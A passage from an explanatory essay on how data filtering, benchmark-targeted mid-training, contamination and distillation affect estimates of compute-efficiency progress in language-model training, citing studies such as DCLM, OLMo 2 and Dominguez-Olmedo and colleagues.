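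| Corpus | Core, 138 billion tokens | Core, 276 billion tokens | MMLU, 138 billion tokens | MMLU, 276 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 38.7 | 41.9 | 26.3 | 37.3 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 44.1 | 48.9 | 38.3 | 50.8 |

Expressing the 5.4-point difference as compute means estimating how much longer the model would have to train on the weaker corpus to catch up. Even with twice the compute, the FineWeb-Edu model scores below the shorter DCLM-Baseline run on both tests, so the multiplier is more than 2. If each further doubling added another 3.2 points to its Core score, it would need 3.2 times the compute of the DCLM-Baseline run to reach 44.1. The same calculation for MMLU gives 2.1. These figures are only rough illustrations because they are based on a line through two points and a fixed model size.

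*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* describes a more careful conversion. For each corpus, researchers trained 53 models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. They fitted a scaling law that predicts a model's loss on benchmark answers from its size and training tokens, and a curve that converts this loss into accuracy. Together, these give the best accuracy each corpus can produce at any level of compute, and therefore the compute multiplier between any two corpora.

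The paper's own filter, BETR, selects pages similar to benchmark questions. Averaged over ten benchmarks, it gave a compute multiplier of 4.7 over text that had passed only lighter filters, and of 1.8 over the DCLM classifier applied to the same pool. Dividing 4.7 by 1.8 suggests a multiplier of about 2.6 for the DCLM classifier alone. On Nemotron-CC, the same division gives 1.9. The rules and better text extraction had already improved both pools, so these figures cover only the last step of cleaning.

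Individual tasks also differ widely from the average. On Nemotron-CC, BETR's multiplier over unselected text was 10.4 for ARC-Easy, 5.2 for MMLU and 1.8 for WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The researchers suggest that filtering helps most when the useful information is concentrated in particular documents, as with school science, and least when a model can learn the skill from almost any text.

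### The comparison with Llama 3 8B

The best-known DCLM result is a 7-billion-parameter model that nearly matched Meta's Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less compute.

| Model | Training tokens | Core | MMLU | All 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM 7B | 2.6 trillion | 57.1 | 63.7 | 45.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 57.6 | 66.2 | 46.3 |

Filtering was not the only difference in this test. The DCLM team added collections of code and mathematics to their web text. They ended training with two separate phases on a mixture containing 30 percent mathematics, then averaged the parameters of the two resulting models. Meta used its own training recipe as well as its own text.

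Much of the 6.6-fold difference also comes from how Meta divided its compute between model size and training data. Llama 3 8B was trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, about five times as many as the DCLM model. The Chinchilla-based correction used for Qwen3-32B reduces the difference from 6.6-fold to 4.1-fold with the original constants and to 2.6-fold with the refitted ones. The correction is just as rough here, but it brings the result close to the multipliers from controlled experiments.

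A model about the size of Llama 2 7B was trained on 276 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline alone, without the added code and mathematics. It scored 5 points higher than Llama 2 7B on MMLU with a seventh of the compute. However, it scored slightly lower on Core (48.9 compared with 49.2) and lower on the full set of tasks (31.8 compared with 34.1).

The DCLM study is also the source of the threefold spread that Gundlach and colleagues give for most web corpora at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. The narrow range of scores among the four older corpora is consistent with that spread. Gundlach and colleagues also credit the DCLM team with claiming a tenfold gain for DCLM-Baseline. Both figures could be right, because the first describes the spread among older corpora and the second describes the advantage of a newer one. The factor of three is therefore not an upper limit on what better filtering has added, and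 Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that recent corpora such as UltraFineWeb could have a larger effect.

### Running out of selected text

A multiplier measured at 10²² FLOP may not hold at 10²⁶. In DCLM, methods that did well at small scales also tended to do well with 6.9 billion parameters. For ten methods, the correlation between scores at that size and scores at 2.8 billion parameters was 0.98. But the ranking of methods can stay the same while the multiplier changes. The main reason to expect a change is that strict filtering can leave too little text to train on without repetition, and DCLM's design leaves this out. At every scale, the pool is about 57 times as large as the training set, so a filter can keep as little as 1.8 percent of the text before any has to be repeated.

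A frontier developer's pool of text does not grow with the training run in this way. The full DCLM pool is 57 times as large as a training set of 4.2 trillion tokens, but Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens. Training on that many tokens would take more than nine passes over DCLM-Baseline. Under the usual discount for repetition, those passes are worth about as much as fresh text seven and a half times the size of DCLM-Baseline.

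Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, used CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, to demonstrate the problem. They compared training on a full pool of 128 million image-caption pairs with training on the 10 percent that a popular filter ranked highest. After 128 million training examples, counting repeats, the model trained on filtered data was 7.5 percentage points more accurate across 18 tasks. After about 450 million, the model trained on the full pool was ahead, and the other model had seen each of its pairs about 35 times.

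They describe the error after n examples as

y = a × n^b + d

where d is the error that remains after unlimited training and b is a negative number that measures how useful the data is. After k repeats, they replace b with

b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

so that the usefulness of an example halves every τ repeats. A small, excellent set starts with a better b but loses it quickly, while a large, mediocre set starts lower and declines slowly. The best filter therefore depends on the compute budget. With 32 million training examples, the strictest selections they tried did best and the top 40 percent did worst, but with 640 million the order was reversed.

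The crossing point may differ for language models. In CLIP training, a model compares every image with many captions, so doubling the dataset quadruples the possible comparisons. Goyal and colleagues therefore think a larger pool might delay the crossing even in CLIP.

### Does the best filter loosen even without repetition?

In the experiments with BETR, the best share of text to keep rose with compute although no model saw any text twice. The fitted rule is

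F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where F is the percentage of tokens to keep. It gives 4 percent at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 13 percent at 10²² FLOP. The researchers' explanation is that larger models can learn from noisier but more varied text, whereas small ones need careful selection.

If the rule continued to hold, developers should stop using this filter at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is less than the largest training runs use. However, the BETR study tried only four settings between 3 and 100 percent, and its results beyond 6 × 10²¹ FLOP are extrapolated. The study also doubts that a power law holds as the share approaches 100 percent. The best share rose much more slowly when the model size stayed fixed and only the length of training increased.

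Nait Saada and colleagues ran a similar test with ordinary quality classifiers and found no clear trend after allowing for noise. They think the results probably differ because the other study relied on extrapolation. The two teams also used different filters and data pools, and a filter aimed directly at benchmarks may become too narrow sooner than a general one.

Filtering still helped at the largest scale in the BETR study, 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (about 6 × 10²² FLOP). Filtering with the DCLM classifier raised average accuracy on the ten benchmarks from 63.3 to 64.8 percent. More than half of this gain came from MMLU, which rose from 54.6 to 63.1 percent, while accuracy fell slightly on four of the other nine benchmarks.

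### The case for no filter at all

Mohri and colleagues asked which text gives the best model when compute is unlimited. They trained models of many sizes, for many passes, on 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, then measured average loss on three cleaner collections of text. With little compute, the raw text gave the worst results. With enough compute, it beat all five filtered versions, provided the model had at least 330 million parameters. A model with 15 million parameters showed no sign of ever doing better on the raw text than on most of the filtered versions.

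They also added two kinds of junk to the pool. The first was invented words made from random letters, and large models trained for long enough did almost as well with it as without it. The second was additional web pages with their words in random order. With enough training, the 330-million-parameter model did better with most amounts of this scrambled text than without it, perhaps because scrambled pages still show which words occur together. The researchers' explanation is that a large network, unlike a small one, has enough spare capacity to process bad text in separate parts of itself.

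The compute needed to reach the crossing point rose steeply with pool size. For a model with a billion parameters, raw text overtook the RefinedWeb version after about one pass over the 670-million-token pool, three passes over a pool of 2 billion tokens, and ten over a pool of 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues predict from such measurements that the full 240-trillion-token pool would beat its RefinedWeb version at around 10³⁰ FLOP. They put the largest current pretraining runs near 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast that runs will reach 10²⁹ by 2030.

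That prediction extends results from pools of at most 10 billion tokens to one 24,000 times as large. One of their two methods assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, so 10³⁰ FLOP would mean training a model with about 17 trillion parameters on some 42 passes over all of Common Crawl. The result also concerns loss on general text, which filtering improves less reliably than benchmark scores. A small random sample also contains fewer duplicates than the full crawl.

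Even so, given these experiments, it is unsafe to apply a multiplier of 3 or 5 from small runs to frontier models. Strict filters would probably lose their advantage long before 10³⁰ FLOP, since DCLM-Baseline keeps only about a sixth as much text as the RefinedWeb rules do. A large run would likely do better with a looser filter, though the gain over the raw text would be smaller. Mohri and colleagues still expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is the bottleneck.

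### Could better selection steepen the curve?

The theoretical argument that the gain could grow with scale rests on a 2022 study by Sorscher and colleagues, which Gundlach and colleagues cite. It found that error can fall exponentially as well-chosen data is added. Each halving of the avoidable loss from limited data would then take the same number of additional examples, whereas under a power law with the Chinchilla exponent of 0.28, each halving takes about 12 times as many tokens.

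The idea is that as a random sample grows, more of its examples teach the model nothing new, and good selection skips them. Even a small improvement in the exponent would matter. If better text raised it from 0.28 to 0.30, the saving in tokens would grow by 18 percent with every tenfold increase in training data. But to keep choosing only the most useful examples, a developer needs a pool that grows faster than the training set. For developers of large language models, the training set is growing faster than the pool, and experiments on web text mostly suggest that the gain from selection shrinks as training data grows.

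### Adding quality to the scaling law

If a single number could describe the quality of a corpus, developers could calculate the value of filtering instead of measuring it for every case. The quality-aware scaling law of Subramanyam and colleagues would make this possible. For their 63 small language models, trained on 100 million to 10 billion tokens with up to half the documents corrupted, the fitted law is

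L = 3.44 + 1442/(D^0.396 × Q^0.401)

Here Q is the share of clean documents, and 3.44 combines E with the model-size term, because model size did not vary. The formula implies an effective data of D × Q^(γ/β), so how fast effective data falls with quality depends on the ratio γ/β. The researchers instead conclude from the low value of γ alone that effective data falls more slowly than quality.

| Task | β | γ | γ/β | Effective data when Q = 0.5 |
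|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language modeling | 0.396 | 0.401 | 1.01 | 50% |
| Language modeling, tested on other text | 0.391 | 0.337 | 0.86 | 55% |
| English–German translation | 0.250 | 0.173 | 0.69 | 62% |

In language modeling, corrupting half the documents halves the effective data, as if the corrupted documents taught the model nothing. A model trained with those documents filtered out would reach the same loss with half the compute. This differs from the finding that scrambled pages can help, but the models here were small and saw each document only once.

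Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether quality behaves like a single scale, meaning that training on cleaner text also makes a model better at predicting dirtier text. It mostly did when they degraded text by shuffling tokens, but not when they sorted real web pages by classifier score. The scores seem to reflect style and subject as much as cleanliness, so a single Q is unlikely to describe the difference between two real corpora. Other proposed laws use different measures, such as how far a text can be compressed or how much of it is synthetic.

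### Is a filter a method?

Filtering, like deduplication, counts as data progress under the usual definition, but a filter is itself an algorithm. After 416 training experiments, the DCLM team found a better way to choose among web pages that had already been collected, and anyone with the same archive can now use it. Improved text extraction is even more clearly software. Gundlach and colleagues' broad definition of a training algorithm would cover both filtering and text extraction.

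Counting filtering as data or as a method can greatly change the share of progress credited to data. If better filtering added a factor of 3, data's share of the progress from the first large Transformers to 2023 is about a third when filtering counts as data and zero when it counts as a method. Measured from the LSTMs of 2012, data's share is only 12 percent even when filtering counts as data.

For forecasting, whether an improvement is labelled data or algorithms matters less than how it came about, and this one came from research. The DCLM team could not rely on human judgment to choose their classifier's training examples, because people's ratings of pages were of limited use in predicting which text makes a better model. They tried candidate sets of examples, trained models on the text the classifier selected with each set, and kept the set that scored best on the benchmarks.

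## When training data is aimed at the benchmark

By adding text that resembles the test questions, developers can match training data to the test much more closely than the DCLM team did. This can raise the score quickly, and the rise then appears as a saving in compute in any efficiency estimate based on that score. Whether the saving extends beyond the test depends on why the score rose.

### Leaked questions, practice and general ability

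GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems on which Qwen3 did much better than Llama 2, has 1,319 test questions and a separate training set. If a developer's corpus happens to contain the test questions and their answers, a model may remember them. Researchers call this contamination and agree that it spoils the test.

A developer may instead train a model on the benchmark's official training set, or on millions of new problems in the same style. The model then gets practice at this kind of task without seeing the test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and do not regard it as cheating. Their term also covers subtler choices, such as picking a pretraining mixture because small models trained on it did well on benchmarks.

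A model may also score higher because it has become better at reasoning in general, in which case it should improve on tests that nobody prepared it for. People who quote efficiency estimates usually mean this kind of improvement, but the GSM8K score alone is not enough to tell it from practice or memory.

Checks for test questions leaking into training data have become fairly thorough. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-copies and tasks that match in meaning. A check like this can catch a reworded test question, but it does not measure how much practice for the benchmark the remaining tasks give.

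### Why the last stretch of training matters so much

The learning rate sets how far each update moves a model's parameters. Large steps make early learning fast but keep the model from settling. In annealing, the developer lowers the learning rate to zero or nearly zero over the last part of pretraining. Text from this stage probably influences the model more than the same amount of earlier text, partly because no later training overwrites what the model learns from it. Developers therefore tend to save their best text for the end, which is the idea behind mid-training.

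*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes this stage for OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers took a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 4 trillion tokens and annealed it several times from that same point, using different text each time, for 50 billion tokens per run. They measured mathematical ability on a sample of 200 GSM8K questions.

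| Text used for annealing | Multiple-choice tasks | Written-answer tasks | MMLU | GSM8K sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before annealing | 69.6 | 63.2 | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| Same mixture as in pretraining | 74.0 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 27.0 |
| Better web pages and reference text | 75.2 | 63.8 | 63.1 | 28.5 |
| Better web pages, reference text and instructions | 74.2 | 64.1 | 63.0 | 46.0 |
| Better web pages, reference text and more mathematics | 75.7 | 69.7 | 62.3 | 52.0 |

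Annealing on the old mixture raised multiple-choice scores by 4.4 points, compared with 6.1 points with the mathematics mixture. Those 4.4 points are method progress, since the text did not change. On school mathematics, however, neither annealing alone nor better web pages raised the score. It rose only when the mixture included instructions or more mathematics. Someone who only compared the model before and after mid-training would attribute both effects to the new text.

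Very little text is enough to raise a benchmark score sharply. Walsh and colleagues also ran much shorter anneals, including one that mixed about 200 million tokens of mathematical text with nearly twice as much web text. The run was about 0.015 percent as long as pretraining, yet the score on the GSM8K sample rose from 28.5 to 63.5, while MMLU went from 59.8 to 60.1. The mathematical text included the GSM8K training set and 7,924 copies of training problems with the numbers changed.

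With so little data, the model probably already had most of the skill to reason about arithmetic and learned how to use it on questions of this type. Another of their experiments supports this. TinyGSM is a collection of 11 million problems in the style of GSM8K, with solutions written as computer code. Annealing on an annotated version of it left the score at 25.0. Annealing on a version in which a language model had rewritten the solutions as ordinary explanations gave a score of 65.5. The second run was twice as long, but the form of the solutions seems to have mattered far more than the problems.

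After its full mid-training, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 62.9 on ten benchmarks, up from 53.0. Before its own mid-training, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 averaged only 58.9, despite using about 2.3 times as much compute. Almost two thirds of the smaller model's gain came from two benchmarks, GSM8K (24.1 to 67.5) and a reading test called DROP (40.7 to 60.8). On the other eight, the smaller model averaged 62.6 and the larger one 62.8. Matching a model trained with 2.3 times the compute is still a substantial gain, though some of it came from the falling learning rate.

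### Changing the mixture for the last fifth

In *Does your data spark joy?*, Blakeney, Paul and colleagues (2024) tried a broader change. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens and changed only the data mixture near the end, so total compute stayed the same. Lightly filtered web pages went from 34 percent of the text to none, while specialized sources rose from 7 to 35 percent and computer code from 22 to 35 percent. The next table shows the scores when the new mixture filled the last 10, 20 or 30 percent of training.

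| Test | Never | Last 10% | Last 20% | Last 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7 | 20.5 | 23.0 | 24.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 17.2 | 20.4 | 23.4 | 24.2 |
| MMLU | 35.7 | 43.2 | 42.6 | 41.8 |
| Language understanding | 61.5 | 60.4 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
| Overall average | 35.4 | 38.5 | 39.3 | 38.9 |

Mathematics and programming scores kept rising as the new mixture took up more of the training. MMLU peaked when the mixture's share was 10 percent and the overall average peaked at 20 percent, while language understanding fell slightly throughout. Blakeney and colleagues conclude that the mixture, which was used late in training, is not simply better text, and that training on it from the start would probably not give a better general model.

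However, the specialized text did more than prepare the model for one test. When they repeated the 10 percent run without the mathematical sources, GSM8K fell to 11.4 and MMLU to 29.7, both lower than when the mixture was left unchanged. Reading comprehension also fell, from 37.0 to 26.5, and only programming held up.

### Larger models need less practice

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that annealing on the GSM8K and MATH training sets improved the validation scores of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 by 24.0 percent on GSM8K and 6.4 percent on MATH. The improvement was negligible for the 405-billion-parameter model. Meta attributes this to the larger model reasoning well enough without practice on such specific examples, though it may also have had less room to improve. Meta left the training sets of common benchmarks out of the final annealing data so that scores would measure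 how well Llama 3 handles tasks it had not practiced.

OLMo 2 shows a milder version of this pattern. Mid-training added 43 points on GSM8K for the 7-billion-parameter model, 38 for the 13-billion model and 23 for the 32-billion model. An efficiency gain measured on a small model, using a benchmark that its training data targeted, could therefore greatly overstate the gain for a frontier model.

Targeted mid-training has since become routine in open recipes. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a 100-billion-token stage. To build it, the developers searched for sources that improved particular abilities, then tested whole mixtures, including after some post-training. Synthetic mathematics carried over from OLMo 2 makes up 10.7 percent of the stage's data, and instruction data makes up 5 percent. The team also built a new tool for removing test questions from the training data. *The Finetuner's Fallacy*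 (2026), from the company DatologyAI, questions the habit of saving specialized text for the end. Its researchers repeated small collections on chemistry, music and mathematical proofs from the start of pretraining. The models did better in those fields and kept their general abilities.

### From extra points to a false saving

Suppose a benchmark score rises by s points for every tenfold increase in training compute. If task-like text adds Δ points at the same compute, the apparent efficiency gain is

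10^(Δ/s)

With s = 15 and Δ = 9, this is 10^0.6, or about 4. The new recipe would reach the old score with a quarter of the compute, even if the model had not improved at anything else.

Blakeney and colleagues also trained a model with the original mixture on half a trillion tokens, which shows how much doubling the compute improved each test score. The last column below roughly converts the gain from using the new mixture for the last 20 percent of training into the compute that would have given the same gain.

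| Test | Points from doubling compute | Points from the new mixture | Apparent efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4.6 | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| Overall average | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 11.0 | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| Language understanding | 0.1 | −1.4 | below 1 |

Depending on the benchmark, the same change of text at the end of one training run is equivalent to anything from a 3.5-fold saving in compute to a small loss. For programming, the change in score can't be converted into a compute multiplier, because the score fell slightly when compute doubled. These multipliers are rough, but the differences between them are too large to ignore.

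The distortion can be larger when the target score is easy to reach. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that older models do no better than guessing on MMLU until training compute reaches about 10²² FLOP. After fine-tuning on 64,000 multiple-choice questions, models began to beat chance at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If a researcher measured progress by the compute needed to beat chance, this small amount of fine-tuning would look like a 17-fold gain in efficiency.

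### Giving every model the same practice

People outside an AI lab can't see how much training its models had on the kind of task a benchmark tests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues worked around this by giving every model much more of that training before the test. If the training stops helping after a certain point, models that started with little of it should catch up with those that started with a lot, and any remaining gap must have another cause.

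They collected 56 base models, meaning models without post-training, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They divided them at November 2023, around when developers began to mention instruction data and benchmark-guided mixtures in their reports. For each benchmark they fitted

accuracy = r + a × max(0, log C − c) + θ × New

where r is the score from guessing, C is pretraining compute, c is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and New is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones. The coefficient θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Llama 2 70B took ten times the compute of Llama 2 7B and scored about 69 on MMLU instead of 45, so a 7-point lead would pass for an efficiency gain of about 2.

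The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data for each benchmark, making three passes through it. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks (about 30 million tokens). For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems (200 million tokens). The older models improved much more, and the newer models' lead disappeared on both tests. On MMLU, that lead was −0.5 points, and it was only +0.5 when the researchers tuned the learning rate for the newer models alone.

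Several further experiments support their explanation:

- Fine-tuning only some of the older models created a gap much like the one between old and new. Fine-tuning all of them removed it again.
- On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead in the usual format, which compares how likely the model finds each answer. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, a large lead appeared.
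- Scoring MMLU in the other format, without lettered options, removed the newer models' lead there too.

The newer models seem better at answering multiple-choice questions, but they don't necessarily contain more knowledge. Memorization of test questions would not explain why their scores depend on the question format.

The adjustment greatly reduces the apparent rate of progress. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best score at each level of compute, with one line for the older models and another for all the models, and measured the area between the lines. Giving the models equal practice shrank that area to about a sixth of its size. The efficiency gain need not shrink by the same factor. If the lines were parallel, the area would be proportional to the logarithm of the gain, so an apparent tenfold gain would shrink to about 1.5-fold.

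The remedy was less complete on harder tests. The lead vanished on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and on MuSR, a reasoning test. But it shrank by only 19 percent on MMLU-Pro and 33 percent on the hardest MATH problems, and remained significant on both. The practice material may have been a poor match for these two tests. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. Some of the lead that is left could still reflect a real advantage.

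### What equal practice hides

The result is strong evidence that practice explains the newer models' lead on MMLU and GSM8K, but weaker evidence that those models were no better than the older ones. Six hundred thousand worked problems can teach both mathematics and the format of a test. If a newer model had already learned that mathematics during pretraining, giving the older models the same practice would erase a real advantage along with an artificial one. The method also assumes that practice has stopped helping by the end of fine-tuning. The older models caught up, which suggests that it had but does not prove it.

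Equal scores at equal compute can also hide progress, because developers now often train small models for much longer than is compute-efficient. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of compute to train. According to the Chinchilla formula, Llama 3 8B used about twice the minimum compute for its predicted loss with the original constants, and more than five times the minimum with the refitted ones. Llama 2 70B was close to the minimum in both cases. To match it, Llama 3 8B must have gained roughly a factor of two to five in compute efficiency from other sources. Meta changed the architecture very little and credits the improvement over Llama 2 mainly to better, more varied data and greater scale. Better text, apart from any practice for the benchmark, could therefore have contributed substantially to that gain.

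Equal fine-tuning also has practical limits as a correction for efficiency trends. Adjusting these fairly small models took about 10,000 hours on H100 chips. The method requires access to the models' parameters and enough suitable practice material, which may not exist for long tasks or may belong to a single company. Where feasible, it is still much better than comparing raw scores.

Training on benchmark-like data also affects how to read the filtering experiments. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that some corpora look better partly because they contain more text resembling benchmark tasks. They point to DCLM-Baseline, whose filtering classifier was trained on a popular post-training dataset. Nobody has yet shown how much of DCLM-Baseline's advantage would remain if models trained on other corpora got the same amount of practice on those tasks.

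### New questions detect memory better than practice

Researchers can also write new questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of problems designed to match GSM8K. Two models that predate GSM8K did about equally well on both sets, which suggests that the new problems are no harder. Some newer model families did worse on the new questions than on the old ones, while many of the strongest models showed little difference.

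*Task Contamination* (2023) compared how models performed on datasets published before and after their training text was collected. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite it as one of two studies in which models often did better on the earlier datasets.

A drop in score on new questions is a sign of memorization. If the score doesn't drop, the result is harder to interpret, because a model that has practiced heavily on GSM8K-style problems should also do well on new ones in the same style. For example, the organizers of a public ranking chose GPQA and MuSR as unlikely to have leaked, since GPQA's makers restrict access to the questions and MuSR was recent. Newer models led on both benchmarks, but lost the lead once older and newer models had equal practice.

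Benchmarks that developers do not look at while building a model are more informative. Walsh and colleagues set aside several of these while developing OLMo 2. Mid-training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 5.8 points on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, by 3.6 on MMLU-Pro and by 3.4 on TriviaQA. The improvement carried over to these tests, though it was much smaller than the 43-point gain on GSM8K. Walsh and colleagues also list GSM8K as held out, because they had looked at only 200 of its questions. But the mixture included GSM8K's training set, so the benchmark was held out only in the sense that the model had not seen the remaining questions.

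### How much to correct the trend

There is a good case for making no correction. People who want a model to solve school mathematics problems, write programs or answer questions about chemistry benefit when a developer trains it for that work. If a benchmark is a fair sample of such work, text that raises the score with little compute has reduced the compute needed for something useful. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and compare it to athletes training at altitude before a competition in the mountains. However, the gain is specific to the task, and a forecaster who applies it to AI abilities in general is assuming that it carries over to other tasks.

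Anson Ho of Epoch AI expects benchmark targeting to make software progress look faster than it is. He guesses that the correction needed is modest, because models do generalize to some extent beyond the tests, but he says he does not know how to be more precise. The estimates based on perplexity are largely unaffected, since practice on multiple-choice questions does little to help a model predict Wikipedia text. His comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b is more vulnerable because it relies on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark.

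The correction to the yearly rate also depends on how many years the measurement covers. Suppose researchers measure a threefold efficiency gain every year, and targeting the benchmark gives the newest model a one-time fourfold advantage. Over five years the measured gain is 243-fold, and removing the fourfold advantage lowers the yearly rate from 3 to about 2.3. Over two years, removing the same advantage lowers it from 3 to 1.5. If developers aim more of their training text at benchmarks each year, measuring over a longer period does not reduce the correction, because the inflation grows every year too.

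## Distillation, synthetic data and training environments

Much of the practice material in recent training mixtures comes from other models. A language model rewrote the TinyGSM solutions that helped OLMo 2, and earlier Qwen models generated trillions of tokens for Qwen3. Such text is hard to classify as progress in data or in methods, because it improves the corpus but somebody had to devise the procedure that produces it. Training the model that generated the text and running it to produce the text also took compute, which developers rarely add to the training compute of the model trained on it.

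### Three kinds of help from another model

Distillation, in the strict sense, trains a small "student" network on the predictions of a larger "teacher". Ordinary training shows the student only which token came next. The teacher gives a probability for every possible token, so the student also learns which other tokens were plausible. The training text can stay the same. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, trained their student, DistilBERT, on the same Wikipedia articles and books as its teacher, BERT. DistilBERT has 66 million parameters to BERT's 110 million. It scored 77.0 on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tests, or 97 percent of BERT's 79.5.

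People now also use "distillation" to mean training on text written by a stronger model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks at Qwen2.5 models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The Qwen2.5 models needed several times less pretraining compute for a given score on GPQA, and orders of magnitude less on MATH. The essay's tentative estimate across a broad range of tasks is a several-fold saving. The loss from using a smaller student also varies by test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3 on MATH and 71.5 on GPQA, while a student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9 and 33.8.

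In rewriting, a model restates an existing page in another form, such as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters learned up to 7.7 times faster from its synthetic text than from RedPajama, and 2.7 times faster than from the synthetic part of Nemotron-CC. Dividing the two figures suggests that Nemotron-CC's synthetic text was itself about 2.9 times as efficient as RedPajama. This estimate is rough because the two speedups were measured at different accuracies, each set by its own baseline. Both speedups count only the training of the final model and exclude the compute used to write the synthetic text.

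A model can also write new lessons and exercises for training other models. Microsoft's Phi models, for example, learned largely from textbook-style synthetic text. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that generating the synthetic data for one of them, phi-4, took about 25 percent as much compute as pretraining the model. If that data had made training ten times as efficient, counting the compute used to generate it would reduce the gain to eightfold. The 25 percent does not include the compute used to train GPT-4o, the stronger model that wrote the text. Adding more synthetic text may also eventually stop helping. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the benefit of synthetic mathematics text leveled off near 300 billion tokens.

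### Charging for the teacher

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give a rule for adding up the compute. With the usual approximation of 2N operations per token for a prediction, it becomes

C_total = 6 × N_S × D_S + p × 2 × N_T × D_S + t × 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S is the student's size and D_S is the number of tokens it trains on. N_T and D_T are the same quantities for the teacher. The first term is the compute used to train the student, the second is the compute used for the teacher's predictions on the student's text, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher. The factors p and t, each between 0 and 1, set how much of the teacher's compute to count.

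DistilBERT shows how much depends on these two factors. Epoch AI estimates that DistilBERT's training compute was about 3 percent of BERT's, but doesn't show the calculation. For the next table, we assume this estimate covers only the student's own training.

| What the total includes | p | t | Compute as a share of BERT's | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 0 | 0 | 3% | 33 |
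| Student's training and teacher's predictions | 1 | 0 | 4.7% | 21 |
| Student's training and teacher's training | 0 | 1 | 103% | 0.97 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 104.7% | 0.96 |

The same model is a 33-fold gain if the teacher's training is excluded and a slight loss if it is included. If ten students shared one teacher and a tenth of its training were counted toward each, the gain would be 6.8-fold.

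Even the 33-fold figure overstates the gain, because DistilBERT did not quite match BERT. A proper compute-equivalent gain would compare DistilBERT's training compute with the amount ordinary training needs to reach the same score of 77.0, which is probably less than BERT used. DistilBERT also started with a copy of every second layer of BERT. When Sanh and colleagues started from random parameters instead, the score fell by 3.7 points, more than the 3.0 points lost when they removed the teacher's predictions. Much of the benefit therefore came from reusing a trained network rather than from better text or a better design.

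Busbridge and colleagues tested the rule with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. According to the scaling law they fitted, training a teacher for a single student always produces a worse student than spending the same total compute on ordinary training. If a teacher already exists, distillation works better up to a level of compute that rises with the student's size, beyond which ordinary training does as well.

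The right value of t depends on the question. A company that wants to know what a small model would cost it today can set t to zero, because the teacher already exists. Someone who wants to know how much compute the whole field needed to reach an ability has to count the teacher's compute once and divide it among everything the teacher was used for.

### Rewriting with and without outside knowledge

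Roberts and colleagues charge for writing the text but not for training the rewriter:

C_total = 6ND + 4 × N_r × R × D

R is the share of training tokens that are rewrites, and N_r is the number of parameters in the rewriting model. The 4 is the sum of two operations per parameter for each token read from the original page and two for each token written in the new version.

The first experiment mixed FineWeb-Edu with rewrites of its pages by SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The best share of rewrites in the mix rose from under 10 percent at a training budget of 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32 percent at 10²² FLOP. At the larger budget, the model trained on the mix had 22 billion parameters, so the rewriting added less than 2 percent to its training compute. But training SmolLM2 had taken about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, eleven times the larger budget.

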